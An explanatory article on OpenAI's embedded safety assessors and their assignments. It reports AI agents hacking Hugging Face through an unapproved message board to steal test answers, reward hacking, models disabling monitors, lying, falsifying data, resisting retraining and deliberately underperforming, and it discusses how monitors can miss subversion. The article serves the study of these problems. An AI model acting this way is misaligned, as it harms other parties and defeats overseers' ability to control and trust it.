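# OpenAI's four embedded assessors of November 2026 and what each was asked to test

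## What did OpenAI announce, and why did it bring assessors inside?

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced that it had signed agreements with four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, to assess its models and safeguards. Their staff will work inside the company with access to some of its internal systems, an arrangement OpenAI calls embedded assessment. Outside testers have examined OpenAI's models since GPT-4, but they mostly received a nearly finished model shortly before its public release. The new assessors will look at models that OpenAI is still training or that its own staff are using.

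Apollo Research specializes in studying scheming, its word for AI models covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals. METR is best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI systems can finish on their own. Transluce is a research lab that studies how models behave and builds open tools to do so. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations to learn why it behaves as it does.

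The terms differ between agreements. The main source is OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, reprinted in Releasebot's *OpenAI Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Two of the assessors also describe their own terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo posted its reporting plans on social media, and the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). In the table, "not stated" marks a point that OpenAI's announcement does not specify.

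| Assessor | Legal form | Subject of assessment | Start | Length | Planned output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Not stated | Whether models try to undermine the means of controlling them, and whether anyone would notice | Not stated | Four months | Two public reports |
| Goodfire | Company; exact form not stated | Monitoring, debugging and alignment of training runs, by analysis of model internals | Not stated | Not stated | Findings for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication along the way |
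| METR | Not stated | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; possibly a second assessment, of monitors | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Transluce | 501(c)(3) nonprofit | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's post-training alignment evaluations | Early December 2026 | Six weeks | One public report, with an unredacted version for a board committee |

Not all four assessors are firms, since 501(c)(3) is the American tax category for charities. METR's row has the least detail, partly because of how the announcement was worded. OpenAI wrote that it "intend[s]" to conduct two assessments with METR, and the two sides have yet to agree on the scope of the one on monitors. OpenAI's general rules give all four assessors some freedom to publish, but the company named no specific report or date for METR. Transluce's six-week assessment is a first round. Transluce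 and OpenAI intend to conduct a second, with broader access, over about eight weeks in early 2027.

OpenAI said that reports by independent assessors can show people how labs evaluate and manage risks as the technology advances, and that assessors with deep access may uncover failures the company did not anticipate. OpenAI also had commitments to meet. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had pledged something similar in September, and the company had accepted independent assessment of its safety controls under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On the day of the announcement, Altman told a conference that outside opinion on safety work was "going to be increasingly important and valuable", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

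### From training to release

A large model first learns from a very large body of data. It can then continue a text, but it is not yet much of an assistant. The later stages of training, called post-training, shape how the model behaves.

Much of post-training is reinforcement learning (RL). In an RL run, a model attempts tasks, such as programming problems with an automatic check, and the training process adjusts it towards behavior that scores well. Each attempt leaves a record, called a rollout, which contains the model's actions and often its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Researchers call a chain of thought "raw" when it hasn't been summarized or filtered.

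If the automatic check has a flaw, a model can score well by exploiting it instead of solving the problem, which is known as reward hacking. Because the exploit scores well, the training run will reinforce it, and the developers may see only that the scores are going up.

During training, engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, which researchers can compare to find out when a habit appeared. Apollo Research gives an example from its earlier joint work with OpenAI, in which models could increasingly favor the grader's preferences over a user's instructions, or over preferences that OpenAI's leadership had stated, as reinforcement learning went on. A tester with only the last checkpoint might have seen the end result, but would have needed earlier checkpoints to see the change.

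After training a model, OpenAI usually uses it internally before anyone outside the company can. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published two days after the announcement of the four assessors, divides a model's life into three stages. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to keep them away from outside systems. During internal deployment, when the company uses a model for its own work, it tests alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) and watches behavior closely. External deployment is release, when the company has to deal with misuse by customers as well as misaligned behavior, both at a much larger scale.

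It is easy to underrate internal deployment, in which AI agents can work on the infrastructure of the company that made them. In another of the posts that Releasebot reprints, OpenAI describes Pando, a system that stores and serves the company's own code. One engineer designed the core, teams of AI agents built it, and the project went from kick-off to production in ten weeks. One check on such agents is a monitor, a system (often itself an AI model) that reviews what models do and flags suspect behavior. A monitor helps only if it covers the relevant activity and somebody acts on what it flags.

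Developers have begun to collect their evidence in safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. That use can be a release, an RL run still in progress, or a model's work on the company's code. The four assessors are most concerned with the last two.

### What outsiders could test before

Outside testing at OpenAI used to come late, sometimes after a model's release. METR and Apollo tested GPT-4o when its text version was already public, according to the *GPT-4o System Card*, the safety document that accompanied the model. Testing came earlier for o3, a 2025 model. In its answers in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI listed METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs among its independent assessors and wrote that assessors had received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final launch candidates.

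OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives the fullest account of the old arrangement. Some outside organizations ran their own tests, which for GPT-5 covered scheming, deception, working for long stretches without help, planning laboratory work and offensive hacking. OpenAI gave testers early checkpoints, some of its own test results and, where needed, versions of the model with fewer safeguards. Several organizations could also read the model's chain of thought directly, because some misbehavior may show up only there. OpenAI's example was sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms because it detects a test.

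At other times OpenAI asked outsiders to check its method instead of repeating its experiments. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, the company wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make it through further training. Few organizations outside the big labs could run that experiment, so OpenAI spent several weeks sharing rollouts and details of its approach with outside reviewers and changed the final procedure in response to their comments. A third group, experts in particular fields, tried the models on realistic tasks from their own work and scored how much the models helped. OpenAI reviewed and approved what its assessors published.

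This testing was substantive, and the gpt-oss review in particular had an effect. But OpenAI's "early model checkpoints" were early only relative to release. The standard package gave testers a model and perhaps some results, but no access to the training run that had produced the model or to how OpenAI's staff were using it in the meantime. The pattern lasted into the summer of 2026. In July, Apollo Research tested GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared it with recent OpenAI models and pre-release checkpoints.

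Apollo Research's post *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (29 September 2026) collected three objections that METR and other evaluators had raised earlier.

One reason is that some of the most severe risks of losing control of an AI system may arise during internal deployment, often long before release. Apollo's examples are a misaligned model that starts a rogue copy of itself inside the company, and a model that tampers with the training of its successor. If either happened, a test in the weeks before launch would come too late and would be aimed at the wrong thing.

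Another reason is that the danger depends as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. Questioning the model can't establish whether the company's monitors cover every place where it runs, or what staff do when a monitor flags something. An outsider with access only to the model has to take the company's word on both.

The remaining objection is evaluation awareness. Models can recognize when they are being tested, and may then behave better than they otherwise would. Apollo Research lists, among the results of its joint work with OpenAI, a demonstration that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behavior. Embedded assessors will still face this problem, because models may recognize their tests too. But the assessors may also get records of what models did outside tests, along with the reasoning the models wrote at the time.

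Apollo wrote in the same post that it had been taking steps toward becoming an embedded evaluator, so it has a stake in this. But its points about timing and procedures hold regardless, and the field already had a well-known example by the time of the post.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology. Altman called it "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The models were working through a test at the time, and customers were not using them.

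Two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, then investigated how the agents had behaved. METR published their findings on 26 August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents had coordinated a hack lasting several days through a shared message board that nobody at OpenAI had approved.

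Jackson and Ford (2026) note in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that around 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox, collaborated on the message board to try to cheat on the task they had been given. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face to get the answers. This was the familiar pattern of reward hacking, getting the score without doing the work, but here it involved attacking another company's systems. OpenAI had also missed several chances to notice what was happening, the earliest in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using the message board.

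Apollo Research argued that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. An outside tester on the old schedule would have arrived after the damage was done. The message board also depended on many agents running at once in OpenAI's environment, which a tester running one model elsewhere would not have had. Nor would such a tester have learned that an OpenAI team had seen a warning sign in May. A late test might still have revealed a general willingness to cheat, which would have been worth knowing, but it would not have led anyone to the message board.

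An embedded assessor would not necessarily have caught it. OpenAI's own staff, who already had inside access, missed it for weeks. Access makes it possible to notice such things, but someone still has to look in the right place and have the standing to be heard. The incident is a strong argument against relying on late tests alone, but a weaker argument that outside assessors will do better.

### What OpenAI said it wanted in September

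OpenAI set out its plans for outside assessment on 22 September 2026, in a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with external safety experts. The document names four areas for assessment and seven principles for how the work should run (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Ahmad wrote that access should let assessors "challenge our assumptions" and reach their own conclusions about whether the safeguards work.

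Much of the document depends on two definitions. A safety claim is a specific assertion about a model that bears on its safety and that evidence can test. Whoever makes the claim should name the risks and conditions it covers, and its assumptions and limits. A safety case gathers such claims into one argument for why the company is managing the risks of some activity adequately, and it has to be open about its uncertainties and about whatever risk remains. For an assessor this is a convenient way to divide the work. "Our models are safe" is not something anyone can check in six weeks, or in four months. "Training did not incentivize subversion", which is one of the claims Apollo will examine, might be. (Subversion is a model's attempt to undermine the means by which its developers align or control it or its successors.)

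One of the four areas is independent assessment of the safety cases themselves, from training to external deployment. Constantin reports that OpenAI expects several assessors to take different parts according to their expertise. They would check whether the evidence is sound, whether OpenAI's teams followed the conditions set in a safety case, and whether training methods reward deception, reward hacking or the circumvention of restrictions.

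Another area is the safeguard stack, the layers of protection around a model. OpenAI wants assessors to have what it calls grey box access to these, which in security testing usually means partial knowledge of how a system works. Assessors would try jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to drop its restrictions, and would check whether the safeguards stop a model from giving people dangerous new abilities in hacking or biology. OpenAI also asked for authorized tests under realistic operating conditions, including tests of how agents interact with access controls and sandboxes, which the summer's events had made an obvious concern.

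The seven principles give a lab time to fix what assessors find before they publish, and the document also lets labs request redactions. The November announcement repeated both provisions. They conflict with the aim of informing the public, but each has a decent reason. A report on an unfixed security hole could help attackers exploit it, and assessors who see unreleased models will see trade secrets. How much the provisions limit what the public learns depends on how often OpenAI uses them, and for how long.

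Six days later OpenAI went further, writing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier RL run. This requirement would apply during training, well before there is a product to test. OpenAI acknowledged that it has not yet reached this goal. It called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power, because new behavior emerges at each level of capability. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practice and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

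The November pilot covers only some of this. All four assignments concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, where OpenAI chose to begin, and they fall mostly under the assessment of safety cases. METR's possible second assessment, on monitors, would also cover part of the safeguard stack. None of the four assessors is assigned to test jailbreaks or whether a released model could help someone build a weapon. OpenAI promised to support outside assessments of a broader range of safety questions in the coming months. It is still "exploring" embedded assessments of whether it complies with its own safety frameworks, although in September it had already said it wanted outsiders to check whether its teams keep to the conditions of their safety cases.

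## What is Apollo Research asked to find out?

Apollo Research started in the spring of 2023. In a review of its first year, Apollo Research (2024) described itself as an evaluation organization focused on deceptively aligned AI systems, meaning models that only appear to share their developers' aims. For the UK AI Safety Summit, it built a demonstration in which language models under pressure strategically deceived their users.

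Most of its work since then has been on scheming, which is hard to test for because a model that schemes well looks just like one that doesn't scheme.

Apollo's best-known study, from December 2024, tested six frontier models. In a talk about the results, *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke said that to scheme, a model has to pursue a goal, understand its own situation, and be able to conclude that deception would serve the goal. The researchers supplied goals in the prompt and strongly nudged the models to pursue them. Claude 3 Opus, given a misaligned goal, disabled a monitoring system. OpenAI's o1 lied about its actions in over 85% of cases when the researchers questioned it afterwards. The study was good evidence that models could scheme, but much weaker evidence that they would do so without the nudge.

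The study distinguished two forms of deception. In covert subversion, a model takes an unwanted action and tries to avoid detection. In deferred subversion, it complies for the wrong reasons, such as expecting more freedom later. Deferred subversion is harder for an assessor to detect because there is no bad action to find.

### Training models not to scheme

In 2025 Apollo and OpenAI tried to train scheming out of o3 and o4-mini, two models then in public use. Neither model was capable of a long, coherent scheme, so the researchers instead measured covert actions, in which a model hides what it does, strategically leaves out important information, or lies. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, explained this in the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?* The test scenarios ran to perhaps five or ten steps. Some gave the model a goal in the prompt, while in others any goal had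 to come from the model itself.

The training method, deliberative alignment, teaches a model to reason about written principles before it acts. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

It's hard to know how much of that reduction to believe. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine alignment* reports that the models often noted in their chains of thought that they were probably being tested, and that researchers showed this awareness itself lowered the rate of scheming. So the training may have taught the models both to be more honest and to behave well when they suspect a test, in unknown proportions.

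Apollo Research has kept testing the successors to those models, which are now several generations old, and the basis for its conclusions has changed. In November 2025 it found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sometimes falsified data, pretended to have finished tasks or denied its own earlier actions, but judged the model likely incapable of causing a catastrophe by scheming. It reached a similar judgment on GPT-5.2 a month later. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex scored nearly perfectly on tasks that test whether a model can sabotage AI research, and beat the human baselines. In its summaries for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Apollo no longer cited inability, and wrote instead that it had found no evidence of substantially higher risk than in the models it used for comparison.

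Such a comparison is reassuring only to the extent that the older models are safe. If each model is slightly but not substantially worse than the last, a series of favorable comparisons could hide a large change. The claims in the pilot are stronger because they concern what OpenAI's models have done and would do, without comparing them to older models.

### The assignment

Apollo Research is sending a team of six to work within OpenAI for four months. People have used "scheming" to mean different things, so Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) narrowed the question to subversion.

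That leaves out a lot of bad behavior. A model that falsely tells a customer it has run the tests is being dishonest, but it isn't attacking OpenAI's controls, as it would be if it switched off a monitor. Some cases will fall in between. Agents that break out of a sandbox to steal the answers to a test may do so only to get a high score, but they have also defeated a control and spoiled an evaluation.

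The definition doesn't mention motive, which may matter. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) collects recent cases in which models seem to reason like schemers in the service of decent values. In one, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 tried to steer its own training to preserve its values. N8 Programs doesn't count such cases as scheming proper, but they probably should count under Apollo's narrower question, because a model with good reasons for resisting retraining is still resisting it, and its developers may have been right to want the change.

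Apollo tries to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims, a method it proposed in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The earlier *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn et al., 2024), written mostly by Apollo staff, sketched how a developer could argue that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe through scheming. By October 2026, Apollo had four claims that, in its view, developers must be able to make confidently to continue developing frontier AI safely. OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, contains nearly the same four.

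| Subject | Apollo's version, October 2026 | OpenAI's version, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Subversion was not incentivized | Training did not incentivize subversion |
| Evaluations | Strong evaluations and red teaming suggest no propensity for subversion | Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion |
| Internal use | Subversion was never attempted | Models have not attempted subversion |
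| Reasoning | Subversive reasoning would be detected | Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable |

Two of the rows differ in substance. OpenAI's claim about evaluations is easier to satisfy than Apollo's, because it is a conclusion about the tests rather than about the model. In the row on reasoning, "detected" means that a monitor would catch it, while "detectable" could mean only that the evidence would be there for anyone who looked. Perhaps nobody intended a difference, but Apollo will have to decide which version it is testing.

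Apollo plans two public reports, one on training incentives and the other on evaluations, internal deployment and detectability. Each will describe Apollo's methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it couldn't assess, though OpenAI may request redactions. OpenAI also divides the assessment into two stages, but its announcement doesn't assign claims to them. Each stage may end in one of the reports.

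For the first stage, OpenAI said it would provide:

- selected models, both public and unreleased, and selected training checkpoints;
- relevant training data and evaluation results;
- records of training interventions;
- monitoring systems, and the behaviors they flagged;
- researchers who can provide context;
- tools and computing power for Apollo's own tests.

NPR reported that Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company hasn't approved in advance. By early December, Apollo was complaining publicly that OpenAI had read the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. OpenAI disputes this.

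### Did training reward subversion?

Because this claim concerns what the training process rewarded, an assessor can investigate it partly without testing the model. Suppose that on one programming task the automatic check is in a file that the model can edit. An attempt that edits the check gets full marks, while an honest attempt at a hard problem often fails. On that task, the RL run therefore rewards the model for tampering with the check.

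Apollo could look for such tasks in the training data. The intervention records should also help if they show where OpenAI's staff noticed a problem during a run and changed something. To measure the effect, Apollo could give the same tempting situation to an early and a late checkpoint and see whether the late one tampers more often. Rollouts would be the most direct evidence, because they show which attempts the training process rewarded. OpenAI names training rollouts in its description of METR's access but not in its first-stage list for Apollo, though "relevant training data" may include them.

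A single task that rewarded subversion would make the claim literally false. But one such task in an enormous run might have no effect on the model, so a useful report would also have to show how often subversion was rewarded and whether it then became more common.

If Apollo finds no such task, the run could still encourage subversion. Six people can't inspect everything in a large run, so they may miss one. A run may also encourage subversion without containing any single task that appears to encourage it.

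*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, which Apollo Research published in July 2026 from its work with OpenAI, is relevant here. It starts from the fact that visible misbehavior has been falling in frontier models. Either the models are becoming aligned, or they are getting better at doing whatever they believe their grader rewards. The study found that production reinforcement learning, the training used for real products, increases reward-seeking, so that models increasingly favor the grader's preferences over a user's.

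Reward-seeking is different from subversion but could lead to it. A model that seeks high scores will behave well wherever good behavior earns them, and its training data may contain nothing alarming. But it also has an incentive to get around any monitor that keeps it from scoring well. Whether models generalize this way is an open question. The checkpoint comparison might answer it, but a search for tasks that explicitly rewarded subversion would not.

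Small errors in training data can also create an incentive to be dishonest. In a case N8 Programs describes, Claude Fable 5.2 was answering a training question and recognized that the published answer was wrong. It suspected that the answer key repeated the mistake, and reasoned that training would therefore punish the honest answer. Nobody designed the task to teach dishonesty, and the question and answer would look ordinary to an assessor skimming the data for problems.

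The case also shows a model thinking about what training will do to it. A model that can do this could behave well during training while planning subversion for later, and researchers can't distinguish that from sincere good behavior using reward records alone. They might be able to if the model's reasoning is legible.

### Do strong tests bring it out?

Evaluations put a model in a staged situation and record what it does. Red teaming is more adversarial, with people or other models repeatedly changing the situation until something goes wrong. A convincing attempt at subversion in either would refute OpenAI's second claim.

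It is hard to decide what counts as "convincing". If a prompt tells a model to pursue its goal above everything else, and the model then disables a monitor, it may only be taking its instructions too far. Apollo has conceded a similar problem with its own tests. In a discussion of Claude Opus 4 on its *All Science Papers* page, it wrote that its scheming suite measures capability and propensity (what a model can do and what it tends to do) in a way that makes them hard to separate.

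A positive result in an evaluation is less decisive than it sounds, as Apollo's Opus 4 results show. Apollo compared an early checkpoint with the version that Anthropic released. With no goal in the prompt and no nudge, the released model schemed about half as often as the early one. With a strong nudge towards a goal, there was no significant change. Whether the released model was better therefore depended on the setting. Apollo had recommended against deploying the early checkpoint, and later said it was still unsure whether that advice had been adequate or overly cautious.

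A clean result can also mislead, because the model may have known it was being tested. This problem came up in the 2025 training study and in Apollo's other joint work with OpenAI. Apollo Research also reported that GPT-5 regularly reasoned about the purpose of its evaluations, and that Meta's Muse Spark, which Apollo tested for a May 2026 report, had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had observed.

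A model can suspect that it is being tested without writing this down. Anthropic used interpretability tools on transcripts of its automated behavioral audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, and a judge scored how far an internal sense of being in a test had influenced what the model did. In 43% of the transcripts, the score was high enough to mean that the awareness had shaped a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier Anthropic models were between 32% and 36%. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behavior.

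However, in the experiments behind the LessWrong post *scheming evals mislead in both directions*, models behaved about the same whether they believed they were in an evaluation or in real use, and a paper from DeepMind and LASR found the same thing around the same time. If that held generally, clean evaluations would be much better evidence of how models behave in real use. But the post questions its own null result, because the automatic detectors in the experiments were unreliable in ways that emerged only when a human read the rollouts. The null result also conflicts with the causal result from 2025. I think the effect of believing they are being evaluated depends heavily on the model and the test. If so, results from other models can't establish whether the effect occurs in OpenAI's.

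Apollo could find out how strong a test is by running it on a model deliberately trained to scheme, which researchers call a model organism. If the test misses the planted behavior, a clean result on an ordinary model means very little. Apollo was already working on scheming model organisms in 2024. The other obvious remedy is to read rollouts by hand, but that is slow work for six people with four months.

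### Has a model tried it during internal use?

The evidence here comes from transcripts of real work inside OpenAI, in which models write code, run experiments and operate infrastructure, and from whatever the company's monitors flagged. A single genuine attempt at subversion, successful or not, would refute the claim that models have not attempted it.

N8 Programs links to an OpenAI misalignment report on GPT-6 Astra covertly underperforming on safety research tasks. This may be a counterexample to the claim. OpenAI hopes to align later models partly through safety research, so doing that research badly on purpose fits the definition of subversion fairly well. Whether it refutes the claim depends on whether the model did this during real internal work or in a test, and on which models the claim covers.

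Suppose instead that Apollo finds nothing. How much has it learned? Say it draws 3,000 transcripts at random from internal use, reads them all, and sees no attempt at subversion. Let p be the true share of runs that contain an attempt. The chance that one random transcript is clean is 1 − p, so the chance that all 3,000 are clean is (1 − p)^3,000. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

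(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%.

If the true rate were higher than 0.1%, a sample this large would contain no events less than 5% of the time. The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. If n observations contain no events, the upper bound on the true rate is about 3/n.

At a rate of 0.1%, a million runs would include 1,000 attempts. The sample doesn't show that any occurred, but it can't rule them out. Apollo would have to review about three million transcripts to lower the bound to one attempt in a million runs. No team of six could read that many without automated reviewers.

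Even the 0.1% depends on assumptions that real transcripts may not meet. One is that the sample is random. OpenAI's first-stage list includes flagged behaviors, which are a sensible place to look for an attempt but can't be used for this calculation, because the rate among flagged transcripts isn't the rate among all transcripts. The calculation needs unflagged transcripts, which aren't on the list, although OpenAI could provide them in the second stage.

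The transcripts also have to be independent. In the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of agents took part in the same attack, so one agent's behavior was a good predictor of the others'. If the 3,000 transcripts come from 30 projects, 100 from each, and all the agents on a project behave alike, Apollo has 30 observations rather than 3,000, and the upper bound is close to 10% of projects.

The bound also assumes that the reviewer catches every attempt. If the reviewer recognizes only half of them, the bound doubles to 0.2%, or 2,000 attempts in a million runs. Even that correction assumes the misses are random, which is optimistic. A careful model might write a subtly flawed experiment that looks like an honest mistake, and a reviewer who can't recognize that kind of flaw will miss it every time, however many transcripts there are.

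An automated monitor that reads every transcript would remove the sampling problem, but not this one. Apollo could also search selectively, concentrating on work where a model has the most opportunity to interfere, such as training its successor or maintaining the monitors. That would give it a better chance of finding an attempt, but finding none would support a less general conclusion. It would make sense to do both and report the results separately.

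### Would anyone see the reasoning?

The value of finding no subversion in a sample depends on whether subversion would leave visible evidence. For current models, the best hope is the chain of thought, because a model planning something complicated may need to write the plan down where a monitor can read it. In July 2025, Apollo Research listed among its publications a paper that called this a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety.

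To test the claim, Apollo needs cases in which it knows subversion took place, so it can check whether the reasoning revealed it. It might instruct a model to sabotage a task, or use a model organism, and then run OpenAI's monitors on the results. This would measure separately whether the chain of thought contained evidence of the subversion and whether the monitors flagged it. The first measurement bears on OpenAI's word "detectable", while Apollo's word "detected" requires both.

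A clear counterexample would be a model that deliberately commits an act of subversion while its chain of thought describes innocent work. It would be hard to prove intent without evidence from the chain of thought, but repeated experiments could help. If a model makes errors only when they weaken a monitor, and never in otherwise identical tasks, chance and incompetence are poor explanations.

Success on planted cases is weaker evidence, because planted cases may be easy. A model instructed to sabotage has no particular reason to hide its thinking, so it may write "I will now introduce the bug", which a model sabotaging on its own initiative would not write. The test set also can't include the cases that matter most, which are those nobody has found yet.

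Training can also make reasoning less informative. If developers penalize a model whenever its chain of thought looks bad, the model may stop misbehaving, or it may keep misbehaving and write thoughts that look better. A monitor that reads only the text can't distinguish the two outcomes. Apollo could therefore also use the intervention records to check whether OpenAI ever trained against the reasoning it now relies on. A result for one checkpoint may not hold for the next, since further reinforcement learning could change how openly the model reasons.

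## What is METR asked to find out?

METR, pronounced "meter" and short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It began as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, and took its current name in December 2023 as it became independent. Donations pay for most of its work. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it makes heavy use of the free model access they provide.

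METR has tested OpenAI's models since GPT-4 in 2023. For most of that time it measured what agents can do, but more recently it has also studied whether agents take unintended actions and whether developers could detect and contain them. The two subjects are hard to separate. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it tried to measure the length of the software tasks the model could finish, but the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. Counting a cheating attempt as a success overstates the model's skill, while counting it as a failure may understate it, since the model might have been able to finish the task without cheating.

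OpenAI has two assessments in mind for METR. In the alignment assessment, METR would search for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest RL run so far. In the monitor assessment, it would examine whether OpenAI's monitors detect bad behavior.

Neither assessment is settled. OpenAI only "intend[s]" to conduct them, and its announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, describes the one on monitors as "preliminarily agreed". A week later, METR's *Updates* page had no post about either, and METR still didn't mention them on its home page on 5 December. Both pages mostly list finished work, so the omissions may mean very little. METR's work at Anthropic is further along. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access.

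### The Frontier Risk Report

The closest precedent is a pilot that METR ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", its term for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It published the results in May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

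Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR also drew on the companies' published safety documents, its own tests of public models, and the findings of a red-teaming exercise inside Anthropic. It then sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards).

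METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

The Hugging Face incident, which came to light in July, supports METR's view that agents could act together without permission and go unstopped for a while. Nobody at OpenAI had approved the message board or the attack. The incident wasn't quite a rogue deployment in METR's sense, though, because OpenAI had started the agents itself.

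METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which of its non-public information METR could use in the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report itself. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit some of its evaluations for approval. But later, in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve what METR published about GPT-5.6 Sol.

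METR acknowledged weaknesses in the pilot. It noted redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. To protect its relationships with the companies, it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

I think the pilot's most serious weakness was that any company could leave silently before approving the use of its information. A company has the most reason to leave when the findings are bad, so a report under that rule will tend to make the industry look safer than it is. Readers couldn't correct for this, because they wouldn't know that anyone had left.

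The assessments at OpenAI would examine motive and opportunity again, in more detail and at a single company. They correspond to two parts of a proposal in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The part on alignment covers the study of incidents inside a company and the possibility that training hides signs of more serious misalignment. The part on control covers whether a developer's agents could cause serious harm without being caught. METR also proposes measuring how much AI speeds up AI research. It has done this at Anthropic, but OpenAI didn't include it in the pilot.

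### The search through one training run

METR would look for whatever went wrong in one training run, whereas Apollo looks for evidence against four claims.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, gave good reasons for working this way in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She warned that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies had got ahead of the science. She argued that companies don't make structured, standardized claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly check, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies do report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training taught the models to game those tests.

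OpenAI's four claims for Apollo partly answer the complaint about structure. They don't help with gaming, because a model that has learned what the tests look like will pass them. An open search might help, since the assessor can look for failures that nobody wrote a test for. OpenAI seems to accept this, because it asked METR to include failures that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors may have missed.

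According to OpenAI, METR's access will include sampling three kinds of material from the run:

- relevant checkpoints;
- rollouts from both training and evaluations;
- records from the systems that monitor for misalignment.

Sampling a checkpoint means running it to get new output. Sampling rollouts could mean either that METR draws them at random from the whole run or that OpenAI supplies a selection. Only a random draw would let METR estimate how common a behavior was. OpenAI promised Apollo records of its training interventions but didn't list them for METR, though the list for METR may not be complete.

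Comparing rollouts from training and evaluations can reveal problems that the evaluations alone would not. If a checkpoint cheated in 2% of its training rollouts on programming tasks but in 0.1% of its evaluation rollouts on similar tasks, then either the tasks differ in some way that matters or the model behaves better when it recognizes an evaluation. Either way, OpenAI's evaluations would be a poor guide to what the model does elsewhere.

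METR would set its own priorities within the chosen run and within whatever access, resources and safety arrangements the two sides agree on. It would also decide how to "iterate on searches, analyses, and elicitation experiments". An elicitation experiment is a deliberate attempt to bring out a behavior. For example, a search might turn up one rollout in which the model edited a file that its instructions had put off limits. To check whether this was an accident, METR could give the same checkpoint the same task 200 times and see whether the model edits the file rarely, say in three attempts, or habitually, say in 120.

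METR could then state the prohibition more plainly and run the task again. If the model stops, it had probably misunderstood its instructions. If it carries on, misunderstanding is unlikely to explain it, and METR has reason to search the run for similar cases in other tasks. The freedom to change direction after a surprise is probably the best feature of the arrangement, because an assessor who had to agree every experiment with OpenAI in advance would mostly find things the two of them had already thought of.

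How much METR could learn about other runs depends on what it finds in this one. From a failure in this run, it can learn about any other run where the same cause is present. If a faulty automatic check rewarded cheating on some task, every run that reuses the task will reward cheating too. If a monitor missed the failure, it has probably missed similar ones in the other runs it covers.

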